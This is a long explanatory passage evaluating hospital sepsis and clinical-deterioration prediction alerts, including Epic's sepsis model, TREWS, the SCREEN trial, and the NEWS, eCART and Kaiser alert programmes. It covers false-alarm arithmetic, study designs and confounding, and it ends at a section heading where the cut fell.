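Several features of the four-system study probably make the model look better than it would to a nurse on the ward. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%, although many of them may have been so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert.

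The researchers identified sepsis using Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that, when computed from records, requires a culture and antibiotics as well as failing organs. A patient whom everyone overlooked, and who never received antibiotics, does not count as a sepsis case, so the study can't show how often the model and the clinicians both missed someone. Staff at the four systems were also receiving the alerts. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a doubtful case, it could have helped create the "sepsis" that made the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that sepsis rates did not change after the switch from version 1, which suggests the effect was small.

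### Why a good model gives mostly false alarms

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four systems but a lower PPV than OHSU, where the AUROC was 0.85. The reason is that the base rate, the share of patients who have sepsis, was 6.4% at OHSU and 1.8% at MetroHealth.

The calculation needs one more measure, specificity, which is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, ran version 2 in silent mode at three Boston-area hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system. With a threshold of 25, they found a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, but a PPV of only 14.5%. We can rebuild that last figure from the others:

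1. Patients developed sepsis in 1,049 of 31,951 hospitalizations, or 3.3%.
2. The model flagged 62% of those 1,049, which is 650 true alarms.
3. The other 30,902 hospitalizations involved no sepsis.
4. With a specificity of 87.6%, the model wrongly flagged the remaining 12.4% of them, which is about 3,832 false alarms.
5. The total is 4,482 flagged hospitalizations, and 650 divided by 4,482 is 14.5%.

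As a formula, where *p* is the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Even a modest error rate of 12.4% produces many false alarms because it applies to a group about 29 times as large as the group with sepsis. Better sensitivity would not help much. A model that flagged all 1,049 patients with sepsis and made the same number of false alarms would have a PPV of 21%. The model would need a specificity of about 98% for half of its alerts to be correct at its present sensitivity.

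When a condition is rare, even a model with high specificity can produce mostly false alarms. Epic's separate model for children flagged 36% of the 189 sepsis cases among 166,943 emergency visits in New York, with a PPV of 3%, TechTarget reports. Those figures imply a specificity of roughly 99%, but the PPV was low because only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis.

The base rate depends on how a hospital defines sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, 2.9% of 198,494 encounters met Sepsis-3, while 1.2% met the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting. With a threshold of 9, the model flagged about 42,000 encounters, and 11.4% of them met Sepsis-3. Only 2,366 encounters met the Medicare-based definition, so the PPV for that definition could not have exceeded about 6% at the same threshold, even if the model had flagged every case. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold that raised the PPV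 above 50%.

A model with a low PPV can still be worth using. Over the 77 days of the Tufts study, the model flagged about 58 hospitalizations a day across three hospitals, including eight or nine in which the patient developed sepsis. If a bedside check takes five minutes, nurses would spend nearly five hours a day on these checks. A hospital might consider that time well spent if it reached eight patients whom nobody had noticed, but not if doctors were already treating seven of them. The number of untreated patients found is therefore more informative to a hospital than the PPV.

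### Counting patients or counting predictions

The 14.5% counts each hospitalization once. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated it hourly. Starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. By this measure, the PPV averaged about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

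Two invented patients show how the same scores can give such different results. A man stays in hospital for 40 hours and never develops sepsis, but his score is above the threshold at 10 of the hourly checks. A woman develops sepsis in her 30th hour. Her score is above the threshold at five checks on the first morning and at four just before the sepsis begins. Counted per patient, the model made one false alarm and one correct prediction, so its PPV is 50%. Counted per prediction, the man's 10 and the woman's first five are false alarms and only her last four are correct, so the PPV is 4 out of 19, or 21%.

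For a patient with sepsis, the per-patient method at Tufts used only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it did not count the woman's false alarms on the first morning. For a patient without sepsis, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Tuttle and colleagues object that choosing the eight-hour window requires knowing when the sepsis began, which a nurse watching the screen does not know. They also note that patients without sepsis had much shorter stays, which left less time for a false alarm.

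The time horizon makes a similar difference. In the four-system study, clinicians would need 24 to 69 evaluations to find one patient who develops sepsis within four hours, 21 to 35 for sepsis within 12 hours, and only four to eight for sepsis at any later point in the stay. An alert on Monday for sepsis that begins on Thursday counts as correct only over the longest horizon. It might justify putting the patient on a watchlist, but a doctor who examined him on Monday would probably have found nothing to treat. The choice of horizon presumably also explains why Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported 109 patients evaluated per case from the 2021 Michigan study, when the study's totals for whole hospitalizations give about eight.

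Neither method gives the exact number of alerts a nurse sees during a shift. Counting patients ignores repeat alerts, and counting predictions treats every high score as a new alert, which few hospitals would tolerate. The actual number lies somewhere in between and depends on how the hospital silences alerts.

### Silencing repeat alerts

A common remedy for repeated alarms, and the alert fatigue they may cause, is to mute a patient's alerts for several hours after each one. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours. This greatly reduced the total number of alerts, and they recommend muting even though the PPV stayed low. Muting removes repeats but doesn't make the first alert more accurate.

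Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour silence, with a more worrying result. When the model was graded hour by hour, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest this is likely because patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alarm earlier in their stay, and the silence that follows can cover the hours when sepsis develops. For example, a man's score might cross the threshold at 9 a.m. because his heart is racing after surgery. The nurse finds no infection, and the software stays silent until 5 p.m. If he develops a fever and his blood pressure drops at 2 p.m., no second alert appears.

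The danger may be smaller than the figure of 0.53 suggests, since a nurse who received an alert at nine may still be watching the patient at two. But the first check can also do harm if she concluded that the alarm was false and now relies on the software to alert her to any change. A hospital could let a steep rise in the score trigger a new alert while alerts are silenced, though neither study tested this. One study measured how many alerts silencing removes and the other measured how much it worsens the predictions, so a hospital that looks only at the first will overlook the worse predictions.

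### Epic's reply

An Epic spokesperson said in response to the Northwell review that most of the studies it covered had tested first-generation models. The spokesperson said the current sepsis model has built-in tools for adapting it to each site and that an independent study had validated it at four health systems. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic also said it already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally.

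Epic is right that the old results do not describe the new model. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from local tuning. All four health systems in the validation had tuned the model, so the study has no untuned version for comparison. Tufts used the untuned version, and its per-patient AUROC of 0.86 falls in the middle of the range for the tuned sites. This comparison is rough because the Tufts patients were different and the researchers applied Sepsis-3 differently. A proper test would run the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients.

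Even with tuning, 74% to 87% of flagged patients at the four systems did not develop sepsis. The reply also does not help patients in organisations that still run version 1.

### Whether patients do better

Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. An alert that is usually wrong could therefore still save lives, but there is little direct evidence that the Epic model's alerts do.

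A before-and-after study summarised by Dutta and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the Epic model. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will also diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die in the year before the alert. The next year, the hospital diagnoses 100 similar patients, of whom 20 die, and 40 patients with mild sepsis, who all survive. The odds of death fall by a third, although 20 patients died in each year.

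Better evidence comes from a randomised trial that assigned 598 emergency patients with sepsis either to standard care or to care with an early-warning flag in the record and an automatic notice to a pharmacist. Together, the flag and notice cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Over 28 days, the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital rose from 22.5 to 24.1. ContagionLive's *Prospective real world study finds Epic sepsis model speeds antibiotics* identifies the model behind the flag as Epic's, and the trial predates version 2 of that model.

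The model that did poorly at Michigan therefore seems to have helped patients in this trial. Both findings can be true, because the trial measured the alert together with the people who responded to it. The trial's lead author, Yasir Tarabichi, told ContagionLive that pharmacists appreciated the system most and felt more involved in decisions. Pharmacists also received the alerts in the most successful redesigns of drug warnings. The trial can't separate the pharmacist's contribution from the score's, since patients in the alert group had both. It also took place at a single centre, and its results for patients with sepsis don't count any unnecessary antibiotics that other patients received because of false alarms.

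## Sepsis alerts that clinicians answered at Johns Hopkins and in Saudi Arabia

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that in most hospitals that have reported figures, clinicians respond to 6% to 45% of alerts, or the hospital employs dedicated staff to respond to them. At five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area, clinicians responded to 89% of the alerts from a sepsis model developed at the university.

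### How a clinician answers a TREWS alert

The Johns Hopkins model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, lab results, notes and medical history. Unlike version 1 of Epic's model, it does not use antibiotics as an input. Before switching it on at each hospital, the developers set a threshold that would have detected 80% of that hospital's past sepsis cases.

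TREWS alerts clinicians without interrupting them, by showing an icon in their patient list. Clicking the icon opens a page in the patient's chart with sections for the nurse's assessment, the provider's evaluation, and treatment. A provider is a physician or an advanced practice clinician, such as a nurse practitioner. The page lists the measurements used in the score and stars the most influential ones. The provider then confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives. A nurse can screen the patient first and pass the alert on.

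Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who used TREWS at one of the hospitals. None fully understood the model, and they did not think knowing its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They valued being able to examine the patient. An emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". Under the FDA's exemption test, a clinician must be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but these clinicians cared more about bedside evidence.

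The developers had accounted for this by having TREWS issue alerts at that hospital only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so the clinician had something to verify. The disadvantage is that a doctor may already suspect sepsis by then.

### How often the answers were right

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and flagged 31,591 of them (6.7%). It flagged 8,033 of the 9,805 encounters in which the patient had sepsis, a sensitivity of 82%. Henry and colleagues report that providers evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. Providers confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated.

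The researchers also identified sepsis cases afterwards from the records. Comparing those diagnoses with the providers' answers gives rough numbers for the four outcomes of a review:

| | Provider confirmed sepsis | Provider dismissed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 5,388 | about 2,200 |
| Patient did not have sepsis | about 5,250 | about 15,400 |

Providers therefore rejected about 75% of the wrong alerts and 29% of the right ones. Their review raised the PPV, the share of alerts that were for patients with sepsis, from about 27% among the alerts they evaluated to 51% among those they confirmed.

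These figures probably overstate the providers' accuracy. As in the four-system study of Epic's model, the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders that suggest a suspected infection, and a provider who confirms an alert is more likely to place those orders than one who dismisses it. The figures are also biased in the other direction, because providers had to say whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and some patients whose alerts they dismissed may have developed it later.

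Whether a provider answered within three hours depended more on the provider than on the patient. Emergency department staff were 22% more likely to answer in time, and so were providers who had recently answered another alert. Providers were less likely to answer in time if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

The patient's condition mattered more for whether providers dismissed the alert. When a patient had sepsis, providers were more likely to dismiss the alert if the patient lacked key symptoms, was younger or was severely ill in general. They also dismissed more of these alerts in the evening and at night. The review was therefore weakest for unusual cases, where an alert is most useful.

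### Fewer deaths after a prompt confirmation

A second study at the same hospitals, which ran until September 2020, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. TREWS had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics, which they then received within 24 hours. Providers confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in this group than among the other 2,657 patients (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

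Faster treatment could explain this. In the study of providers' responses, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when providers confirmed the alert promptly. All 6,877 patients in the mortality study had an alert, but the study did not randomize which alerts providers confirmed. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, nevertheless describes the study as a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review from the same year, is more careful and warns of residual confounding.

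Confounding occurs when something else affects both the response to the alert and the patient's chance of survival. One possible confounder is how clear the case is. Sepsis is easy to confirm and treat in a patient with fever, low blood pressure and an obvious chest infection. It is hard to diagnose in a patient with heart failure, kidney failure and no fever, who may be more likely to die however fast the provider responds. Providers also tended to dismiss alerts for severely ill patients, which would make prompt confirmation look better than it is, and for younger patients, which would make it look worse.

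Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients whose alerts went unanswered for more than three hours may also have had smaller or overwhelmed care teams. A doctor with too many patients may both answer alerts late and be slow to notice a patient's falling blood pressure.

The response may also reflect care that is already under way, a problem that affected the tests of Epic's model too. A doctor who has already ordered a lactate test may confirm the alert immediately, but she would have prescribed antibiotics just as quickly without it. In *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, a critique that has not been peer reviewed, Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) replaced TREWS with a coin toss to show how large this effect could be.

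They used past records of emergency patients with sepsis from two health systems:

1. Starting at triage, they simulated repeated coin flips for each patient and counted the first head as an "alert".
2. If the patient already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L at that moment, they put the patient in the "study" group with a probability of 60%.
3. Everyone else went into the "control" group.

The coin could not have prevented any deaths, but in the first health system 3.3% of the study group died, compared with 6.4% of the control group. In the second, 3.6% and 5.1% died. Patients in the study groups also received antibiotics sooner. The gap in deaths remained after adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, lactate level and severity. It disappeared only when Nemati and colleagues adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result, an adjustment the TREWS study had not made.

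This shows that the design can produce a mortality gap even if the alert has no benefit, but not that the TREWS result arose that way. The critics built their groups from lactate results, whereas the TREWS groups depended on providers' decisions, which may be only loosely related to lactate results. Adjusting for lactate tests also requires care. A test ordered before the alert is a sign that someone already suspected sepsis, but the alert may have prompted a later test, and adjusting for that one would hide some of the alert's real benefit.

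The comparison group combines patients whose alerts nobody answered in time with patients whose alerts a provider promptly dismissed. The first group experienced a delay and the second a probable misdiagnosis, so the 3.3 points cannot be read as the benefit of answering quickly. The study also excluded everyone without sepsis, including any patients who received unnecessary antibiotics because a provider confirmed a false alarm.

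Roy Adams, a co-author who specialises in causal inference, told Freethink that a broad team of experts had tried to control for as many factors as possible. The analysis of antibiotic timing adjusted for the patient's age, chronic illness, severity and symptoms, as well as the shift, the number of recent alerts and admissions in the unit, and the provider's experience with TREWS. These adjustments address part of the concern about workload, but they cannot account for what a doctor already suspected when the alert appeared.

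Both sides have a commercial interest. Johns Hopkins University and two of the researchers behind TREWS are entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, which licenses the technology. One of those researchers, Suchi Saria, founded the company. Two of the critics co-founded Healcisio, a rival start-up. Prompt confirmation probably helped some patients, but the 3.3-point estimate more likely overstates the benefit than understates it.

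### A randomised test of a simpler alert

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured what happened to patients. In one of the three, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% when they did not.

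The SCREEN trial, led by Yaseen Arabi in Riyadh, was much larger, with 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. Its alert used qSOFA, a bedside score that needs no machine learning and gives one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, a breathing rate of at least 22 a minute, and an altered mental state. Two points within 12 hours triggered an alert.

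At first the alert ran silently on all 45 wards. The researchers then made it visible on another five wards every two months, in random order, until every ward had it. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare wards with and without the alert during the same months, and each ward with itself before and after the switch.

Once the alert was visible, the bedside nurse saw a pop-up with instructions to notify the medical team and record that a physician had received the message. The physician saw another pop-up, with a question about whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. "Yes" silenced the alert for 24 hours and "no" silenced it for 12. If the physician chose "remind me later", the alert returned the next time the physician opened the file. The ward's charge nurse received a notification on a mobile device, and managers could see how many alerts their staff had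 answered.

On wards where alerts were visible, nurses acknowledged the alert for 73.4% of the patients who triggered it and physicians for 72.3%, according to Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials. On wards where alerts were silent, the figures were about 12% for nurses and 13% for physicians, probably because some patients changed wards or were in hospital when the alert became visible.

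The alert changed treatment, though less than one might expect from those acknowledgement rates. Among patients who triggered it, 14.2% had a lactate test within 12 hours when the alert was visible, compared with 10.3% when it was silent. For intravenous fluids, the figures were 14.4% and 6.8%. During the ward stay, 80.8% and 72.2% started new antibiotics. Across all patients, however, the average number of days without antibiotics, out of 90, was almost the same, at 83.8 when alerts were visible and 83.9 when they were silent.

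The main results for all admitted patients were as follows.

| | Visible alert | Silent alert | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 15% lower risk |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 14% lower risk |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 12% lower odds |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 24% higher odds |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher odds |
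| New *C. difficile*, a bowel infection linked to antibiotics | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher odds |

### A benefit that appears only after adjustment

The confidence interval for the reduction in deaths runs from 7% to 23%, but the raw death rates were nearly identical. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the benefit minuscule. It calculates from the raw rates that one life was saved per 1,000 patients, although the raw death rate was slightly higher with the visible alert.

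The raw comparison is also unfair, because a stepped-wedge trial collects most of its silent-alert data early and most of its visible-alert data late, and this one continued into the pandemic. On arrival, 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the silent-alert group. More patients in the visible-alert group also had weakened immune systems. The results therefore needed adjustment. The researchers had published their model in advance in *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (2021), so they did not choose it to suit the result. The estimated benefit still depends on how well that model separates the effect of the alert from that of the pandemic.

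A rough calculation suggests caution about the reduction in deaths, because the changes in treatment look small for a benefit of that size. The adjusted result corresponds to one death avoided for every 206 patients admitted, or about 143 deaths in the visible-alert group. If the alert could help only the 4,299 patients who triggered it, as the researchers assumed when planning the trial, that is about 3.3 deaths avoided per 100 such patients. Only about eight more in 100 received early fluids, and about nine more in 100 started antibiotics, though earlier doses and closer observation may have helped others.

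Sensible Medicine blames the extra resuscitation calls, dialysis and *C. difficile* infections on overtreatment, and antibiotics are a plausible cause of the infections. Sicker patients during the pandemic could explain some of the other increases, but the increases remained after adjustment, so anyone who trusts the adjusted death rate has little reason to dismiss them. Sensible Medicine also objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so it left out patients who died soon after going home.

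HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that one of the SCREEN researchers has a pending patent.

### Which comparison each study makes

TREWS had no group without alerts, so its mortality study compared patients by how providers responded to the alerts. Even a perfect adjustment for differences between those patients would not show how many would have died if the hospitals had never installed TREWS. SCREEN had a comparison group without visible alerts. The researchers randomized the order in which wards got the alert, so a busy or badly run ward was no more likely to get it early than late.

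SCREEN, though, tested the alert together with everything that came with it. NEJM Clinician notes that staff had training on the alerts and how to respond to them. Managers also received reports every two weeks on how many alerts their wards had answered. These reports may have encouraged staff to examine patients promptly, or only to click on the alerts promptly.

Neither study isolates the value of clinicians' judgement about which alerts to believe. A physician in SCREEN who answered "no" may have spared a patient needless antibiotics, but the trial had no comparison group in which staff treated every patient with an alert. TREWS providers dismissed about 15,400 alerts for patients who apparently did not have sepsis. The TREWS mortality study excluded all of those patients, so its results don't include any benefit they gained from the dismissals.

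## Deterioration scores that call a rapid response team

Sepsis is only one way a ward patient can become dangerously ill. Many hospitals also compute a deterioration score, which estimates the risk of death or transfer to intensive care from vital signs and other records. A high score should bring a rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to a ward patient who is getting worse.

### From vital signs to a score

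A nurse can work out the simplest scores by hand. The UK's Royal College of Physicians publishes the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), whose current version is NEWS2. It gives up to 3 points for each of six measurements, depending on how far the measurement is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. A woman with pneumonia might score as follows:

| Measurement | Her value | Points |
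|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 92% | 2 |
| Extra oxygen | Yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 0 |
| Pulse | 96 a minute | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.6 °C | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

*A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Veterans Health Administration uses the original NEWS. At 5 or 6 points, the nurse contacts the patient's clinician and repeats the vital signs every two hours. At 7 or more, the nurse notifies the charge nurse and the medical team and calls the rapid response team.

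Even this simple sum can depend on a clinician's judgement. NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for patients whose target saturation is 88% to 92% because of lung disease. If a doctor had put this woman on that scale, her saturation would have scored no points, and her total would have been 5, too low to require a call to the team.

Machine-learned scores use far more data. The latest version of eCART has 97 inputs, including lab results, trends, the time of day and nurses' assessments. Like version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, it uses gradient-boosted trees. It estimates the risk that a patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) compared the score with the original NEWS on 1.77 million past admissions to 21 US hospitals.

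| Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 5 or more | 49.7% | 5.4% | 17 hours |
| eCART of 93 or more | 51.8% | 9.0% | 16 hours |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 28.0% | 9.9% | 3 hours |
| eCART of 97 or more | 38.6% | 14.2% | 5 hours |

At the lower thresholds, eCART produced about 10 false alarms for each true one, and NEWS produced 17 or 18. These figures count every score separately, so they look worse than a count of patients would. In the largest of the three health systems, an older and simpler version of eCART did as well as the new one. The paper lists AgileMD, which sells eCART, among the researchers' affiliations.

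The most important inputs to eCART were breathing rate, delivered oxygen, blood pressure and heart rate, all of which NEWS also uses. But a nurse can see which measurement each NEWS point came from and repeat it, which she can't do with eCART's 97 inputs.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente Northern California runs 21 hospitals and uses a score that ward staff do not see. Its Advance Alert Monitor began in 2013 at two pilot hospitals, where clinicians could view the scores on a dashboard. Before extending it to the other 19, Kaiser removed the scores from the ward staff's screens and put a remote nurse between the software and the ward, according to Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* An alert now reaches the patient in six steps:

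1. Every hour, a logistic regression estimates each ward patient's risk of dying there or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours.
2. If the risk is 8% or more, an alert appears on a dashboard that specially trained nurses watch from elsewhere at all hours.
3. A remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, and they review the case together.
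4. The rapid response nurse carries out a structured assessment of the patient and contacts the physician.
5. The physician can start a rescue protocol, which may include a move to intensive care, or request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.
6. The remote nurse checks the chart later to see whether the hospital staff followed the procedure.

The rapid response nurse has three hours to complete and document her part, and does so more than 90% of the time, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by AHRQ, a US government health-quality agency. Each hospital employs the equivalent of 4.2 full-time nurses for this role, which is exactly enough to keep one on duty around the clock if each works 40 hours a week. These nurses have no regular patients.

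These alerts create little work compared with other hospital alerts. The threshold produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Paulson and colleagues put the total at about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two a day per hospital. Keeping alerts this infrequent limits sensitivity to 49%, so ward staff still have to notice about half of the deteriorating patients without an alert.

Because remote nurses screen the alerts first, ward staff do not receive pop-ups. They hear about an alert from a colleague who has already read the chart and can discuss the patient. According to AHRQ, the remote nurses contact the hospital only if the chart confirms signs of deterioration, but neither AHRQ nor Paulson and colleagues report how many alerts the nurses discard.

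A remote nurse can spot an implausible blood pressure or see that treatment has already begun. But she works from the same record as the software, so she can't tell that a patient looks worse than his numbers. If she wrongly discards an alert, nobody on the ward will know it existed. The rapid response nurse can examine the patient, and so provides the independent check.

### What the 2020 study found

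Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the expansion to the 19 hospitals, which started the programme at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. They calculated past scores from stored records so that they could compare 15,487 hospitalizations that reached the threshold while the programme was running with 28,462 that reached it without the programme in place.

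Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients in the programme group died, compared with 20.4% in the other group. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Fewer patients went to intensive care, and stays were shorter. The crude death rate fell at all 19 hospitals.

The researchers estimate that the programme prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. They also report 520 deaths prevented a year, although 3.0 per 1,000 of the 153,000 annual hospitalizations they cite is about 460.

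The researchers checked whether the extra attention harmed other patients. Among ward patients who never reached the threshold, mortality was no higher after the programme started.

The study was not a randomised trial. The first three hospitals started in random order, but the order of the rest depended on geography and the availability of implementation teams. The adjustment for time trends therefore has to separate the programme's effect from the effects of everything else that improved over three and a half years. The researchers also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. If follow-up ended when the study did, this would slightly favour the programme, because all 19 hospitals were running it in the final month.

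It is unclear how the programme saved lives. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in treatments, how often staff measured vital signs, or changes to patients' resuscitation instructions. Patients in the programme group were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but that would hardly explain fewer deaths. The researchers concede that a broad change in hospital culture could have produced the result. The programme introduced dedicated nurses and standard procedures along with the score, so the study can't show how many of the lives saved depended on the prediction.

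### Alerts that go straight to the team or the ward

Sending an alert directly to critical-care staff does not guarantee a benefit. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, the software notified a rapid response team. Patients in the alert group stayed in the hospital for an average of 8.4 days instead of 9.4, but they were no less likely to die or need intensive care. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study, so it could easily have missed a 16% reduction in deaths. Escobar and colleagues also cite a hospital that automated NEWS, where ward nurses largely ignored the score and deaths did not change.

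Stanford used an alert to prompt the ward's own nurses and physicians to follow a shared procedure when a patient's score on the Epic Deterioration Index crossed a threshold. The index runs from 0 to 100 and comes with Epic's record software. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated this approach on four general medicine units.

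The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. These patients are about equally ill, but only those above the threshold set off the alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is likely to come from the response to the alert. Among 963 patients, escalations were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the threshold, with a wide confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points.

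An escalation meant a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Preventing arrests is good, but a drop in calls is harder to interpret, because patients may have recovered before they needed the team, or the nurse and physician may have done the team's work themselves. The estimate also applies only to patients near the threshold, not to the sickest patients, who score well above it.

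The CONCERN model calculates an hourly risk score for the whole care team from patterns in nurses' charting, such as how often and at what times they assess a patient. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may take an extra blood pressure at 3 a.m. and type a comment about it. Other staff rarely read such comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes the aim as making nurses' expert instincts visible to everyone.

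The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, randomised hospital units at two health systems and covered 60,893 encounters. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower on units with the score (interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch gives the raw death rates as 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, a difference of 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, close to Kaiser's 3.0. The relative reductions differ much more, partly because Kaiser's 16% applies only to patients who reached the alert threshold, whose risk of death was much higher.

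| System | Who gets the alert or score | Design | Deaths | Transfers to intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor | Remote nurse, then rapid response nurse | Staggered rollout, mostly not random | 16% lower | 9% lower |
| Direct alerts | Rapid response team | Randomised trial | No significant change | No significant change |
| Epic index at Stanford | Ward nurse and physician | Regression discontinuity | Not the main outcome | Counted among escalations, which fell |
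| CONCERN | Whole care team | Randomised by unit | 36% lower | 25% higher |

Unplanned transfers to intensive care fell at Kaiser but rose in the CONCERN trial, though deaths fell in both. A transfer can mean that the ward failed to treat the patient in time or that staff recognised the danger early enough to move them. Studies that count every transfer as a bad outcome may therefore underrate a system that works.

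A nurse learns little from a score built from her own charting. The score is more useful to a physician who doesn't know that she is checking the patient every half hour. The method could fail when a nurse has too many patients, because she may chart less often and make a sick patient look safer.

### When a high score does not lead to a call

*A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients* (Ede, Pickworth and colleagues, 2025) covered 390 patients at two English hospital organisations whose early warning scores had reached 7 or more. Of these, 340 survived without going to intensive care, and the other 50 went to intensive care and died. Staff followed the local escalation policy for 43% of the survivors and 72% of those who died. Within four hours, a doctor had reassessed 48% of the survivors and 90% of those who died.

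Ede and colleagues conclude that staff were making nuanced judgements about risk that the score could not capture. Some of the evidence supports this. About three quarters of the survivors improved with treatment on the ward. Another 10% still had high scores when they went home, and many of those had COVID-19 or chronic heart or lung disease. A man with severe lung disease may score 7 on a normal day, and calling a team every time would not help him.

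However, the study can't show how often staff were right not to escalate, because it selected patients by how their stay ended. If a nurse decided that a patient with a score of 8 was fine and he died on the ward that night, he would belong to neither group, because he neither survived nor reached intensive care. The sample therefore leaves out the worst failures to escalate and includes hundreds of patients for whom not escalating turned out well. Reviewers still rated the care of 15% of the survivors as poor. Staff had also not followed the policy for 14 of the 50 patients who died, although all 14 eventually reached intensive care.

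In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, clinicians could choose whether to respond to an alert. They reassessed or treated 1,409 of 2,906 flagged patients within 24 hours. Of the patients who did not get a response, 2.07% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 1.06% of those who got one. Either the patients left without a response were not the safest ones, or responding prevented many arrests among the others.

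The design is biased towards the second explanation. Like the mortality study of the TREWS sepsis alert, it grouped patients by clinicians' responses. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had reviewed him, would apparently count as a patient without a response. That group would then have more early arrests even if the reviews did no good.

Delay can matter as much as the decision. Half of the deteriorating patients in the eCART study reached a NEWS of 7 no more than three hours before the event, and at least a quarter had almost no warning. Kaiser's three-hour limit suits a 12-hour forecast, but it would take up all the warning that a high NEWS typically gives. Gazmuri and colleagues add that hospital software can't calculate NEWS until a nurse has entered the vital signs, which may be long after they were taken.

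### Mandatory calls and discretion

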